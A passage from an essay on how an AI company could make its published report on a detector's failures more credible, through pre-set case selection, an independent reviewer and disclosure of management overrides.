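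Such admissions make the report more credible, but readers can't tell how many similar failures Anthropic left out. A company could reduce this doubt by setting its rules for choosing cases before it knows which ones will be flattering. It might, for instance, include the five cases that caused the most harm and five more chosen at random. The reviewer could then check that nobody had dropped a case because it was embarrassing.

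The reviewer also needs some independence from the rest of the company. Someone who reports to the head of communications may be independent of the detector team but still under pressure to approve an impressive story. Lawyers may prefer to withhold anything a plaintiff could quote. A better choice might be someone from internal audit whose pay doesn't depend on the detector's results or the report's publicity.

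The reviewer would still be an employee, and senior managers could overrule the decision. The company should record each time they do so and give an outside checker access to the full file. Once a year, it could report how many items it published, shared and withheld, the main reasons, and how many times managers overruled the reviewer in each direction. If managers had stopped publication 30 times and ordered it twice, readers would have reason to ask whom the secrecy was meant to protect.
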